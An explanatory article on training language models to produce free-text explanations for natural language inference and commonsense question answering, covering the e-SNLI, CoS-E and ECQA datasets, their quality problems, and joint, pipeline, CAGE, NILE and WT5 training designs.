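# Training language models on free-text explanations for natural language inference and commonsense question answering

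## What are free-text explanations, and why train models on them?

A free-text explanation is a sentence or two saying, in the writer's own words, why an answer is right. Starting in 2018, researchers collected hundreds of thousands of these explanations from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and trained language models on them. They wanted the models to give a reason along with each answer. Most of this work concerns natural language inference and commonsense question answering, two tasks where the answer tends to depend on something the text doesn't state.

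### The two tasks

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and names the relation between them. The answer is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" if it does neither. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) includes an example with the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The answer is contradiction, and a crowd worker explained why by writing, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

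The sentence pairs were collected before the explanations, for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed workers the caption of a photo without the photo. Each worker then wrote three more captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Because both sentences in a pair describe the same imagined photo, readers know they refer to the same event. Otherwise, "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" could be contradictory or neutral, depending on whether the reader assumes one sinking or two. The method produced 570,152 pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as any earlier collection of the kind.

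A gold label is the answer that a dataset counts as correct. For about a tenth of SNLI, including every test item, Bowman and colleagues had four more people label each pair, and used the majority label, chosen by at least three of the five people, as the gold label. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and on 2% no label got three votes. People agreed least about the neutral pairs.

Commonsense question answering is multiple choice. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives this example from its explanation dataset, CoS-E: "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The gold answer is "have fun", and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

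The question comes from *CommonsenseQA*. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built the dataset from ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday concepts joined by relations such as "causes" or "at location". They gave a worker one concept, such as "river", and three others that stand in the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The worker wrote three questions, each with a different one of these three concepts as its answer. All the choices are related to rivers, so a model cannot easily find the answer by picking the word most closely associated with "river".

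CommonsenseQA has two versions, so anyone comparing results has to check which one each paper used. Version 1.0 has 9,500 questions with three choices each. Version 1.11 has 12,102 questions with five choices each, according to *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard*, a page by TAU NLP, the Tel Aviv University group that created the dataset. The group has discontinued version 1.0. One of the two extra choices is another ConceptNet concept with the same relation to the question's concept. The other is a wrong answer that a crowdworker wrote to look tempting. Random guessing scores 33% on version 1.0 and 20% on version 1.11. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) trained the same small model, Google's T5-Base, on each version and got 69% on version 1.0 and 62% on version 1.11.

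T5 is a typical starting point. It has already learned from a great mass of ordinary web text, and fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on examples of one task. Each example pairs an input *x* with a target text *y*, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the target, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In symbols, it maximizes

Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

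Normally the target is only the gold label, such as "contradiction". In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) added an explanation to the target after the label, which required no other change to the training.

### Why highlighted words are not enough

An extractive explanation, unlike a free-text one, marks words in the input as the evidence for the answer. For some tasks, this is enough. Narang and colleagues give the example of a film review that includes the words "the acting was terrible", where highlighting those four words explains why the review counts as negative. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a survey of 65 explanation datasets, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) describe the criteria researchers use for highlights. A highlight should be compact. It should also be sufficient, meaning that the marked words support the answer on their own. Some researchers also want it to be comprehensive,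 meaning that no further evidence is left unmarked.

In the example of the adult with the stick, the obvious words to mark are "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". Both are evidence, but nothing in the two sentences states that holding a stick takes a hand. Only the free-text explanation includes this step, which connects the premise to the contradiction. A human reader fills it in without noticing, which is fine if the reader only wants to be convinced, but less so if the reader wants to know whether the model had the missing step.

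Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, also objects that highlighting the right words leaves out how they relate. The example pairs a premise about drugs that "slow down or halt Alzheimer's disease" with the hypothesis that drugs treat the disease. Adding that slowing a disease down counts as treating it still doesn't give a full argument, and a pre-trained model may already encode that fact without reasoning soundly from it. Abzianidze would rather derive explanations with a fixed structure from formal proofs than use free text, because people can word a good explanation in so many ways that no automatic score grades it reliably. Highlights are easier to score, since a program can count how many of the marked words match a person's.

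People can also highlight the same words for different reasons. *LiTEx* (2025) describes an NLI item in which two people both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that one doesn't wear a tank top in Alaska. *LiTEx* sorted the explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI items, three per item and all written by humans, into eight kinds of reasoning, such as word meaning, logical conflict or factual knowledge. In 61% of the items, the explanations fell into more than one kind even though they supported the same label. One annotator did the sorting, but a second agreed closely on a separate sample. If this sorting is right, a model trained on one explanation per item is learning one acceptable reason among several.

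### Three hopes

The simplest reason to train on explanations was the hope that they would make models more accurate. A gold label in NLI only picks one of three options, whereas an e-SNLI explanation is about twelve tokens long and often includes the fact that determines the answer. Camburu and colleagues drew an analogy to human learning. Students learn a concept from a teacher who explains examples as well as labeling them, and a model might too.

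Researchers also hoped that models trained on explanations would get their answers for the right reasons. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) describes neural networks that were trained to predict which pneumonia patients were in danger and beat traditional methods by a wide margin. But in the training records, patients with asthma died less often than others, because doctors knew they were at higher risk and treated them faster. A model that relied on this pattern would have rated asthma patients as safe.

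NLI has a similar problem with annotation artifacts, which are accidental patterns in a dataset that let a model guess the label without doing the task. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on SNLI hypotheses with the premises removed. The classifier scored 67%. It should have scored near 34%, the result of always choosing the most common label, because the task can't be done without the premise.

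The clues seem to come from the habits of workers in a hurry. To write a false caption, many used "nobody" or described someone as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. To write a true one, they used more general words, such as "animal" for a dog or "outdoors" for a beach, as did the example in their instructions, "There are animals outdoors". Models trained on the full premise-hypothesis pairs also benefited from these clues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93% on items whose label could be predicted from the hypothesis alone and 73% on the rest.

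Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not fix this. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on a test set written by GPT-4, so GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain much the same clues in a stronger form. The problem also remains unsolved for SNLI itself. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a training method that gives less weight to examples heavy with artifacts, which raised accuracy on SNLI by 0.2 percentage points. A much larger gain on the ordinary test set is unlikely, since it has the same artifacts and a model can score higher by using them.

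Camburu and colleagues thought explanations would help because a correct explanation would be harder to produce than a correct label without using the premise. They trained one network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone and a similar one to predict labels from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test items, the label network got 66 labels right, while the explanation network scored fewer than 7 points for correct explanations, with partial credit. This tenfold gap somewhat overstates the difference, because these early networks wrote poor explanations even with the premise. A comparable network that saw the premise got 80 labels and about 28 explanations right. The premise thus improved the labels by about a fifth and the explanations fourfold, so a correct explanation depends on the premise far more than a correct label does. But a model that learns to write explanations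 may still use shortcuts in the hypothesis when it picks the label.

Finally, people wanted to be able to inspect a model's decisions. Narang and colleagues point out that humans are black boxes too. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we ask them to explain their decisions. Hand-written rules would be transparent, but a rule that any review containing "terrible" is negative fails on "This movie was anything but terrible!" Narang and colleagues argue that if accurate systems are going to be opaque, they should at least be able to explain their decisions in words.

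### Plausible or faithful?

One weakness of the comparison with a colleague is that colleagues rationalize. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its answer. Researchers had often conflated the two.

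An SNLI item shows the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. In the premise, a man is inspecting a uniform, and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping." Suppose a model has learned only that "sleeping" goes with contradiction. It correctly answers "contradiction", then writes that a man cannot inspect a uniform in his sleep. This explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the model did not use the uniform to choose its answer.

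Training on human explanations does not by itself ensure that a model's explanations reflect how it reached its answers. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate explanations that people wrote for the gold label, without any knowledge of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg cite text generators trained this way as a case where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Narang and colleagues acknowledged that their own models might just make up a reasonable-sounding story.

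How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who wants a readable argument for an answer can accept a plausible explanation and check it on its merits. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a worse case, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a convincing but misleading explanation may be worse than none.

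Asking people to rate explanations won't show whether they are faithful either. Raters can only report whether an explanation convinces them, and if they already understood how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a large network can be faithful in every detail, since it has to simplify. They suggest judging faithfulness by degree instead, for particular models, tasks and inputs.

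### Notation

Wiegreffe and colleagues use a shorthand to distinguish the models. I is the input, O is the output (the answer), and R is the explanation, which many papers call a "rationale". An arrow separates what the model receives from what it generates.

| Model | Goes in | Comes out |
|---|---|---|
| I→O | The input | The answer |
| I→OR | The input | The answer and an explanation (a joint model) |
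| I→R | The input | An explanation |
| R→O | An explanation | The answer |
| IR→O | The input and an explanation | The answer |

A pipeline chains two separately trained models, I→R and then R→O. In CommonsenseQA, the R→O model gets the answer choices along with the explanation, but not the question. For the hamburger item, it must choose among "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" using only the sentence about a good time with friends.

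## How were e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA collected, and how good are their explanations?

The people who wrote the explanations in e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA all knew the gold answer beforehand and had to justify it, whether or not they would have chosen it themselves. The datasets differ mostly in how much the researchers required of each explanation and how closely they checked it.

### e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues hired crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them a premise, a hypothesis and the gold label. The workers had to explain why the label was right, focusing on what was not obvious and leaving out whatever the two sentences had in common. For an entailment pair, they had to justify every part of the hypothesis that did not appear in the premise. For a neutral or contradictory pair, one reason was enough, since a single unsupported or conflicting detail determines the label.

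The researchers also wanted explanations that made sense on their own. They preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women", because readers can't tell who "they" are without reading the sentence pair.

The quality of free text is hard to control, so Camburu and colleagues split the work into two steps. Workers first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label. For entailment pairs, they had to highlight at least one word in the premise, and for contradiction pairs, at least one word in each sentence. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, a restriction meant to keep them from mixing up the two sentences.

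Workers then wrote the explanation. They had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words with the same spelling. Requiring all of them would have led workers to write ungrammatical sentences. They also had to use some words they had not highlighted, because an explanation has to show how the key words are connected. The web page rejected explanations shorter than three tokens and copies of the premise or hypothesis.

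One premise describes a child laughing in a swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her. The hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The label is neutral, and the worker wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

In all, 6,325 workers wrote one explanation for each of about 549,000 training pairs and three for each of the nearly 20,000 validation and test pairs.

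Some workers got around the checks with templates such as "Just because [the premise] doesn't mean [the hypothesis]", which fits any neutral pair and explains nothing. Camburu and colleagues listed these templates and searched the whole dataset for explanations fewer than ten edits away from one. They found that 11% of the explanations matched, and workers rewrote those.

The researchers graded 1,000 explanations by hand, with partial credit for those that gave only some of the required reasons, and estimated a final error rate of 9.62%. The rate was 7.26% for neutral pairs and 9.38% for contradictions, but 19.55% for entailment. Part of this gap comes from the stricter standard for entailment, because workers had an incentive to be brief and often gave one reason when the pair needed several. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis is also almost part of the premise, which leaves little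 to explain, so workers just repeated it.

The explanations look much worse when judged as logical arguments. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, examined entailment pairs from e-SNLI and items from WorldTree and QASC, two collections of school science questions with explanations. They translated each example into formal logic and checked whether the answer followed from the explanation or, for e-SNLI, from the explanation and premise together. They classified each argument as valid, valid with redundant parts, missing a plausible premise, logically mistaken (for instance, by confusing "some" with "all"), or not a discernible argument. Across the three datasets, most of the explanations they sampled were invalid.

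Some of the arguments judged "invalid" have only very small gaps, though. One WorldTree question is about which trait of bean plants the environment does not affect, and the answer is seed type. The explanation is that seed type is inherited and that an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. Strictly, the answer follows only if the environment affects nothing but acquired characteristics. Even with that assumption, Valentino and colleagues found that the argument needed another premise, linking a change in the environment to the environment itself. Few readers would notice that this premise was missing. Their result is therefore compatible with the 10% error rate, which counts explanations that fail to give the right reasons, not arguments with a step left out. But a model that imitates these explanations will probably leave out the same steps.

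e-SNLI is also a poor benchmark for a model's explanations because it lacks a reliable automatic score, which is Abzianidze's objection to free text. Camburu and colleagues tried BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the word sequences a text shares with reference texts, but it could not separate human explanations from those of their early network. The third human explanation of each pair scored 22.51 when compared with the other two. The network scored 22.40, although it explained only about 28 of 100 pairs correctly.

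Length also varies a lot. In the development set, Abzianidze found that the longest explanations average about 18 tokens and the shortest about 9. Researchers therefore tend to sample 50 to 100 items and grade the model's explanations by hand, which Abzianidze criticizes as slow, unrepresentative and hard to replicate. With 100 items, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, so a five-point difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

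### CoS-E

Rajani and colleagues used a lighter version of the same procedure for CommonsenseQA. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the question, the choices and the correct answer, with the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" They highlighted words in the question that justified the answer and then wrote a short explanation. They could not continue until they had highlighted something and written at least four words, and they could not submit a copy of the question or the choices with nothing added. Afterwards the researchers deleted template explanations, such as those saying that the answer "is the only option that is obvious", and had workers replace them.

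One worker wrote one explanation for each question outside the test set, which produced 8,560 explanations for version 1.0 of CommonsenseQA and 10,962 for version 1.11. Some workers justified the answer by eliminating the other choices, which Rajani and colleagues took as a sign that many of the questions are hard even for people. They acknowledged that many explanations were still noisy after the checks, but found them good enough to train a language model on.

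"Noisy" understates the problem with some of the entries that Narang and colleagues found, because their explanations don't explain the answers. In one question, little Sarah thinks nobody should kiss boys because they have something. The answer is "cooties" and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". Another question is what you fill with ink to print. The answer is "printer" and the explanation is "health complications".

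That last explanation has two words, so the four-word minimum cannot have worked for every entry. Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 134 copies of "health complications" and 529 of "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" in version 1.11, together about 6% of the version. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that about 20% of the explanations are such duplicates, all from a small set and unrelated to their questions.

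This is the main reason researchers often prefer version 1.0. Hase and colleagues chose it because its explanations are better, though some are still bad. One of their examples is a question about when people buy more products. The answer is "economic boom", but the human explanation is "being able to use", which is one of the wrong choices copied out. Version 1.0 also has the discontinued three-choice questions, so anyone who wants five-choice questions with better explanations needs a different dataset.

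### ECQA

Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, built that dataset, and began by deciding what a good explanation should contain. They settled on four requirements:

- **Comprehensive:** it includes all the information needed to explain the answer, especially commonsense facts that are missing from the question.
- **Refutation complete:** it explains why each of the other choices is wrong, or at least not the best.
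- **Minimal:** it has nothing irrelevant or redundant, such as a repetition of the question.
- **Coherent:** the facts form a natural, readable text.

They found no way to check a paragraph directly against these requirements, so they had annotators write a list of facts first. For a question *q* with correct answer *a* and wrong answers *I*, the annotator wrote a set of facts *S*, made up of *S*⁺, which supports *a*, and *S*⁻, which counts against the answers in *I*. Each fact had to be a simple statement that could not be split in two. The set also had to be minimal, meaning that dropping any fact might leave the right answer unsupported or a wrong one unrefuted. The annotator then turned all the facts into a free-flowing paragraph.

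For ECQA, the researchers hired a private firm with its own annotators and a separate quality-control team, rather than using an open marketplace, and made random checks themselves. They asked for at least one fact per answer choice. They also gave all the questions about the same concept to one person, which sped up the work and kept different questions from getting contradictory facts. ECQA covers the same 10,962 questions as CoS-E v1.11, with an average of two supporting facts and four refuting ones.

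The question "Where is a frisbee in play likely to be?" shows how CoS-E and ECQA differ. The choices are "outside", "park", "roof", "tree" and "air", and the answer is "air". The whole CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA paragraph describes a frisbee as "a concave plastic disc designed for skimming through the air" and concludes that while in play it is "most likely to be in the air". It then rules out the other choices, saying that a frisbee can be outside or in a park at any time and ends up on a roof or in a tree only after play.

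ECQA paragraphs average 49.5 words, while CoS-E explanations average 6.8. Much of the extra length is new information. Aggarwal and colleagues report that an ECQA paragraph has about 14 distinct nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that do not appear in the CommonsenseQA item, while a CoS-E explanation has fewer than three.

Three judges compared the ECQA and CoS-E explanations for 100 questions without being told which was which. Overall they preferred ECQA's 92% of the time and CoS-E's 0.3%, and in most of the remaining cases they thought both were bad. They preferred ECQA's even on minimality, 76% to 5%, although they are longer. The margin probably overstates how much the procedure improved on ordinary crowdsourcing. The CoS-E example has five choices, so the comparison seems to use version 1.11, which includes the explanations about horror films and rivers. The judges also rated the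 explanations on Aggarwal and colleagues' own requirements, including refuting the wrong answers, which nobody had asked the CoS-E workers to do.

In a separate check without such a comparison, another three judges gave the supporting facts the top mark in 83% of the samples and the refuting facts in 67%. Refuting an answer is harder than supporting one, as the frisbee question shows. A frisbee in play is usually outside, and often in a park, so the best the annotator could do was point out that being in these places doesn't specifically imply play.

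### Do the explanations help a model find the answer?

Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, did without human judges and measured whether explanations helped a model pick the gold answer. They trained one copy of T5-Base on the questions alone and another on the questions with the human explanations attached. Their score, TREU, adds up two gains in accuracy:

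TREU = (A_EE − A_QQ) + (A_QE − A_QQ).

The first subscript of each *A* stands for the training data and the second for the test data, with *Q* for questions alone and *E* for questions with explanations. So A_QE is the accuracy of a model trained without explanations and tested with them. The score can range from −2 to 2.

| Dataset | No explanations (A_QQ) | Only in the test (A_QE) | In training and test (A_EE) | TREU |
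|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% | 0.591 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% | 0.197 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.5% | 64.5% | 87.8% | 0.133 |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% | −0.157 |

Yao and colleagues repeated the test with BART-Base, a model of a different design, and the datasets ranked in the same order. ECQA does best, which agrees with the human judges. Surprisingly, even the CoS-E explanations add 18 or 20 points once a model has trained with them, so they are useful despite people's complaints about their quality. But the people who wrote the explanations knew the answers, and TREU doesn't distinguish a good argument from an explanation that simply gives the answer away, which also scores very well.

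I would not read much into the rest of the ranking.

 e-SNLI starts from 90.7%, so even perfect accuracy in both conditions would have given it only 0.186, still below CoS-E v1.11. Nor does version 1.11's lead over version 1.0 show that its explanations are better. The gains from training with explanations are almost the same, and version 1.0 had less room to improve.

The drop in accuracy on e-SNLI, from 90.7% to 67.6%, is still striking. It came largely from neutral pairs, where accuracy fell by more than 40%. Yao and colleagues suspect that negation caused this, since people tend to explain a neutral label by saying what the premise does *not* imply, as with the child and the daughter. They advise annotators to avoid such wording, but that is hard to do, because what makes a pair neutral is that something doesn't follow from the premise. The model trained with explanations scored 98.1%,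 so the wording seems to help once a model has been trained on it.

### Explaining someone else's answer

Each explanation in these datasets defends a single answer, but people often disagree about which answer is right. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) cites earlier work in which disagreement over NLI labels persisted as researchers added annotators, so the disagreement is not just carelessness. In Hase and colleagues' study, three of the researchers tried to predict the human answers themselves and got 70% right on SNLI and 72% on CommonsenseQA, though they had not drawn their items purely at random. By contrast, ECQA's annotators marked only 32 questions as ambiguous, perhaps because they had already seen the answers and had little reason to question them.

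In e-SNLI, one group of people chose the labels and another explained them afterwards, so a worker who thought a pair was neutral had to justify "contradiction" if that was the label given. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) contrasts e-SNLI with two smaller datasets, LiveNLI and VariErr, where the same person chose the label and explained it. LiveNLI has 122 pairs with at least ten annotators each, and VariErr has 500 pairs with four annotators each.

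Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the explanations in VariErr and LiveNLI into the eight kinds of reasoning from *LiTEx*, then compared four annotators from each dataset. All four chose the same label for 44% of the VariErr pairs and 22% of the LiveNLI pairs. Some annotators who disagreed on the label had understood the sentences the same way but applied the labels differently. For example, two people might both point out that the premise doesn't mention something, after which one answers "neutral" and the other "contradiction".

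Annotators also differed in the kinds of reasoning they used. One LiveNLI worker relied on social norms and typical causes in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%. With four people per dataset, Hong and colleagues cannot say how common such large differences are, but their results show that an explanation depends on who writes it as well as on the sentence pair.

In e-SNLI, the variety of explanations depends on the label. In the *LiTEx* sample, the explanations fell into more than one kind of reasoning for 78% of entailment pairs but only 48% of neutral ones. Camburu and colleagues also found that incomplete explanations were most common for entailment. Some of the variety may therefore come from three workers each giving a different part of the same full explanation, rather than three separate ways to reach the label.

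The most common kind, at 31% of the explanations, relies on norms, customs and typical causes that the text doesn't mention. *LiTEx* gives the example that wearing white to a funeral is inappropriate, which is true in some cultures and false in others. A reader from another culture could reject such an explanation without misreading either sentence.

Some researchers now treat these differences as something to learn from. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes training language models to imitate a particular annotator's labels and explanations together. e-SNLI can't be used for this because it doesn't identify which worker wrote each explanation.

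## How is a model trained to explain as well as answer?

An explanation can come before or after the label, and one model can write both or several can split the work. These choices determine whether the explanation can affect the answer. For the pair about the adult with the stick, for example, the label "contradiction" could come before or after the explanation "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

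### The e-SNLI joint model

Camburu and colleagues took an existing NLI network, InferSent, and added a part that writes explanations. The network's encoder turns the premise into a list of 4,096 numbers, *u*, and the hypothesis into another, *v*. The network then joins them into one longer list,

f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v],

where |u − v| is the gap between the two lists at each position and u ⊙ v is their product at each position. A classifier takes *f* and gives a probability to each of the three labels. The new part, a decoder, also takes *f* and writes the explanation one word at a time.

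The decoder gets the label too, as the first word of the explanation. During training this is the gold label, so for the stick pair the decoder starts from *f* and "contradiction" and learns to continue with "Holds a stick implies…" At test time it gets the label the classifier predicted, which may be wrong. In one test pair, three young men in hoods stand facing a camera, and the hypothesis is that they are posing for a picture. The gold label is entailment, but the classifier predicted neutral. The decoder then generated a reasonable explanation for neutral, that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean they are posing.

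Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

L_total = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation.

Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct output. The label is one of three, so a network that gives each an equal probability has a label loss of ln 3, or about 1.1. The explanation loss is much larger because it adds up the losses for all the words. Camburu and colleagues report a perplexity of 10.58 for the trained network's explanations, which is roughly equivalent to choosing evenly among 10 or 11 options for each word. At that perplexity, the twelve tokens of the stick explanation would have a total loss of about 12 × ln 10.58, or 28.

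The weight α is meant to offset this difference. Camburu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on the validation set. This value corrects the difference only mildly, since the even guess contributes about 0.7 to the total and the stick explanation about 11. Because they chose α purely for label accuracy, another value might have produced better explanations.

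The classifier learns only from the label loss and the decoder only from the explanation loss, but the encoder learns from both. The explanations can therefore affect the answer only through the encoder. For example, training on "using hands" might lead the encoder to represent "holds a stick" in a way that also helps the classifier. At test time, the classifier picks a label before the decoder writes anything.

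Hase and colleagues later built two versions of this design from a single T5 model, with α = 0.5. They put a word at the start of the input to mark whether the model should answer or explain, and ran the model once for each. In MT-RA, the input for the explanation includes the model's answer. In MT-RE it doesn't, so the model can answer "neutral" and then give an explanation that supports "contradiction", even though both come from the same weights.

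### The pipeline

Camburu and colleagues thought it more natural to explain first and then choose a label, so they also trained separate networks for the two steps. The explainer gets the premise and hypothesis and learns to write the human explanation. It has the same encoder and decoder as the joint model, but no classifier (equivalent to α = 0) and no label at the start of the explanation. They also built an explainer with attention, which lets the decoder look back at words in the two sentences instead of relying only on *f*.

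The other network, the predictor, receives only the explanation, without the premise or hypothesis. For the stick pair, its input is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed", and it learns to output "contradiction".

Wiegreffe and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline with two copies of T5-Base. T5 takes and produces plain text, so the training examples are easy to write out:

- **Explainer input:** "explain nli hypothesis: An adult is walking away, empty-handed. premise: An adult dressed in black holds a stick."
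- **Explainer target:** "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."
- **Predictor input:** "nli explanation: Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."
- **Predictor target:** "contradiction"

The pipeline has 440 million parameters, twice as many as a joint T5-Base model. No training signal passes between the two copies. If the explainer writes something vague and the predictor then wrongly answers "neutral", that error does not help train the explainer. The predictor trains on human-written explanations, so it never sees the explainer's sentences during training.

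A pipeline can only work if the explanation is enough to determine the label, and Camburu and colleagues point out that it isn't always. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park." They still used a pipeline because most e-SNLI explanations do reveal which label they support.

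Wiegreffe and colleagues make the more basic objection that it is strange to write an explanation before deciding what to explain. To write that holding a stick takes a hand, the explainer must already have tentatively classified the pair as a contradiction. But it was not trained on labels, so it has to infer them from the human explanations.

### CAGE

Rajani and colleagues also put the explanation first, but kept the question in the second model's input. Their system, Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations (CAGE), starts with GPT, an early OpenAI language model, which they fine-tuned on CoS-E. They tried two prompts. For the hamburger question, the "reasoning" prompt is the question followed by

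"have fun, tasty, or indigestion? commonsense says"

and GPT learns to continue with the human explanation, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The "rationalization" prompt gives the answer away first:

"have fun, tasty, or indigestion? have fun because"

In both reasoning and rationalization, GPT learns to generate the explanation through the same next-token objective as in ordinary fine-tuning. Reasoning was the main method because it produces the explanation before an answer is chosen. Rajani and colleagues don't count rationalization as commonsense reasoning, since it starts from an answer, but they thought it could make the model easier to interpret.

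The second model is BERT, a Google model that classifies text. For each question it gets three inputs, each containing the question, GPT's explanation and one of the three answer choices, with separators between them. BERT learns from the gold answers to give the right choice the highest score. The explanation is the same in all three inputs, so it helps only if it supports one choice more than the others. BERT can also score the choices from the question without using the explanation.

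Hase and colleagues applied this design to NLI with two T5 models. For the stick pair, one model writes an explanation. The other takes the premise, the hypothesis and that explanation as input and picks the most probable of the three labels.

CAGE also reduces a mismatch that affects the pipeline. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, point out that a predictor trained on human explanations must use generated ones at test time, and that these are worse because writing a correct sentence is much harder than choosing a correct label. The predictor learns to rely on its input more than it should. One remedy is to train the explainer first, use it to generate explanations for all the training items, and train the predictor on those. This took Jang and Lukasiewicz more than four extra hours for e-SNLI. Rajani and colleagues had already done the same for CAGE.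 Some mismatch probably remains, since the explainer was trained on those same items and will tend to explain them better than new ones.

### One explanation for each possible answer

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, take the objection to the pipeline further. If the explainer has to work out the label before writing, and people word their explanations differently for each label, the predictor may only be inferring the label from the wording. On this view, the pipeline is a predict-then-explain model whose explanation encodes the prediction.

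NILE writes an explanation for every label and chooses among them afterwards. It has three generators, all copies of GPT-2, with one trained only on entailment pairs, one on neutral pairs and one on contradictions. Each training text consists of the premise, the hypothesis, a marker and the human explanation, and the loss counts only the explanation's tokens. At test time all three generators write about the stick pair, although at most one of them can be right. In a made-up example, the entailment generator might write "Holding a stick is the same as being empty-handed", and the neutral one "An adult with a stick is not necessarily walking away."

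A fourth model, the explanation processor, scores the labels. It is a copy of RoBERTa, which is a model of the same type as BERT, and it learns from the gold labels. Kumar and Talukdar tried three designs:

- **Independent:** the processor scores each explanation separately, and the label with the highest score wins.
- **Aggregate:** it also looks for evidence against each explanation. An entailment explanation such as "A dog is a cat" is so clearly false that it counts toward contradiction, and a false contradiction explanation counts toward entailment. Evidence against a neutral explanation counts toward neither.
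- **Append:** it gets all three explanations in one text and can combine them in any way.

One version of NILE gives the processor only the explanations, and the main version adds the premise and hypothesis. With those two sentences, the processor could solve the task without the explanations. Kumar and Talukdar left the Append design out of the main version because they couldn't have controlled whether it used the explanations. The Independent design can't ignore the explanations completely, because its three inputs for a pair differ only in the explanation, and it would give every label the same score if it did.

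The processor could still rely on an explanation's style and ignore its content. It could detect from the wording that a sentence was written to defend entailment, then check whether the premise entails the hypothesis without using the explanation. To discourage this, Kumar and Talukdar added wrong explanations in the right style. For an entailment pair, they randomly chose entailment explanations from other pairs and trained the processor to score them below the pair's own explanation. Style alone is then no longer enough for a high score, although they acknowledge that the processor might learn other shortcuts.

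Hase and colleagues' version, ST-RA, needs only two T5 models. A single generator writes all the explanations, with a different candidate answer in its input each time. This makes the method practical for CommonsenseQA, where the choices change with every question and a separate generator for each answer would be impossible. The other T5 then takes each candidate *aᵢ* with its own input *sᵢ*, made up of the task input and the explanation for that candidate. Because the probabilities come from separate inputs, they don't add up to one, so Hase and colleagues rescale them:

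p(aᵢ | all inputs) = p(aᵢ | sᵢ) / Σⱼ p(aⱼ | sⱼ).

Training raises this value for the gold answer. If the gold answer is "contradiction", its explanation therefore has to make that label more probable than the other two explanations make their own labels.

### WT5

Narang and colleagues needed none of this machinery. To get an explanation from T5, they put the word "explain" at the start of the input and added "explanation:" and the explanation to the end of the target. The input for the stick pair is the same as for the pipeline's explainer, and the target is

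"contradiction explanation: Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

The usual loss is summed over the tokens of the target. It has no α, so each token counts equally, whether it belongs to the label or the explanation. Camburu and colleagues' formula would give the same loss with α = 0.5, apart from the fixed word "explanation:".

For an example without an explanation, Narang and colleagues dropped "explain" from the input and trained the model on the label alone. The input begins with "nli", and the target is just "contradiction". The same training run can include examples with and without explanations, which is useful because labels are much cheaper to collect than explanations. At test time, adding "explain" to any input prompts the model for an explanation.

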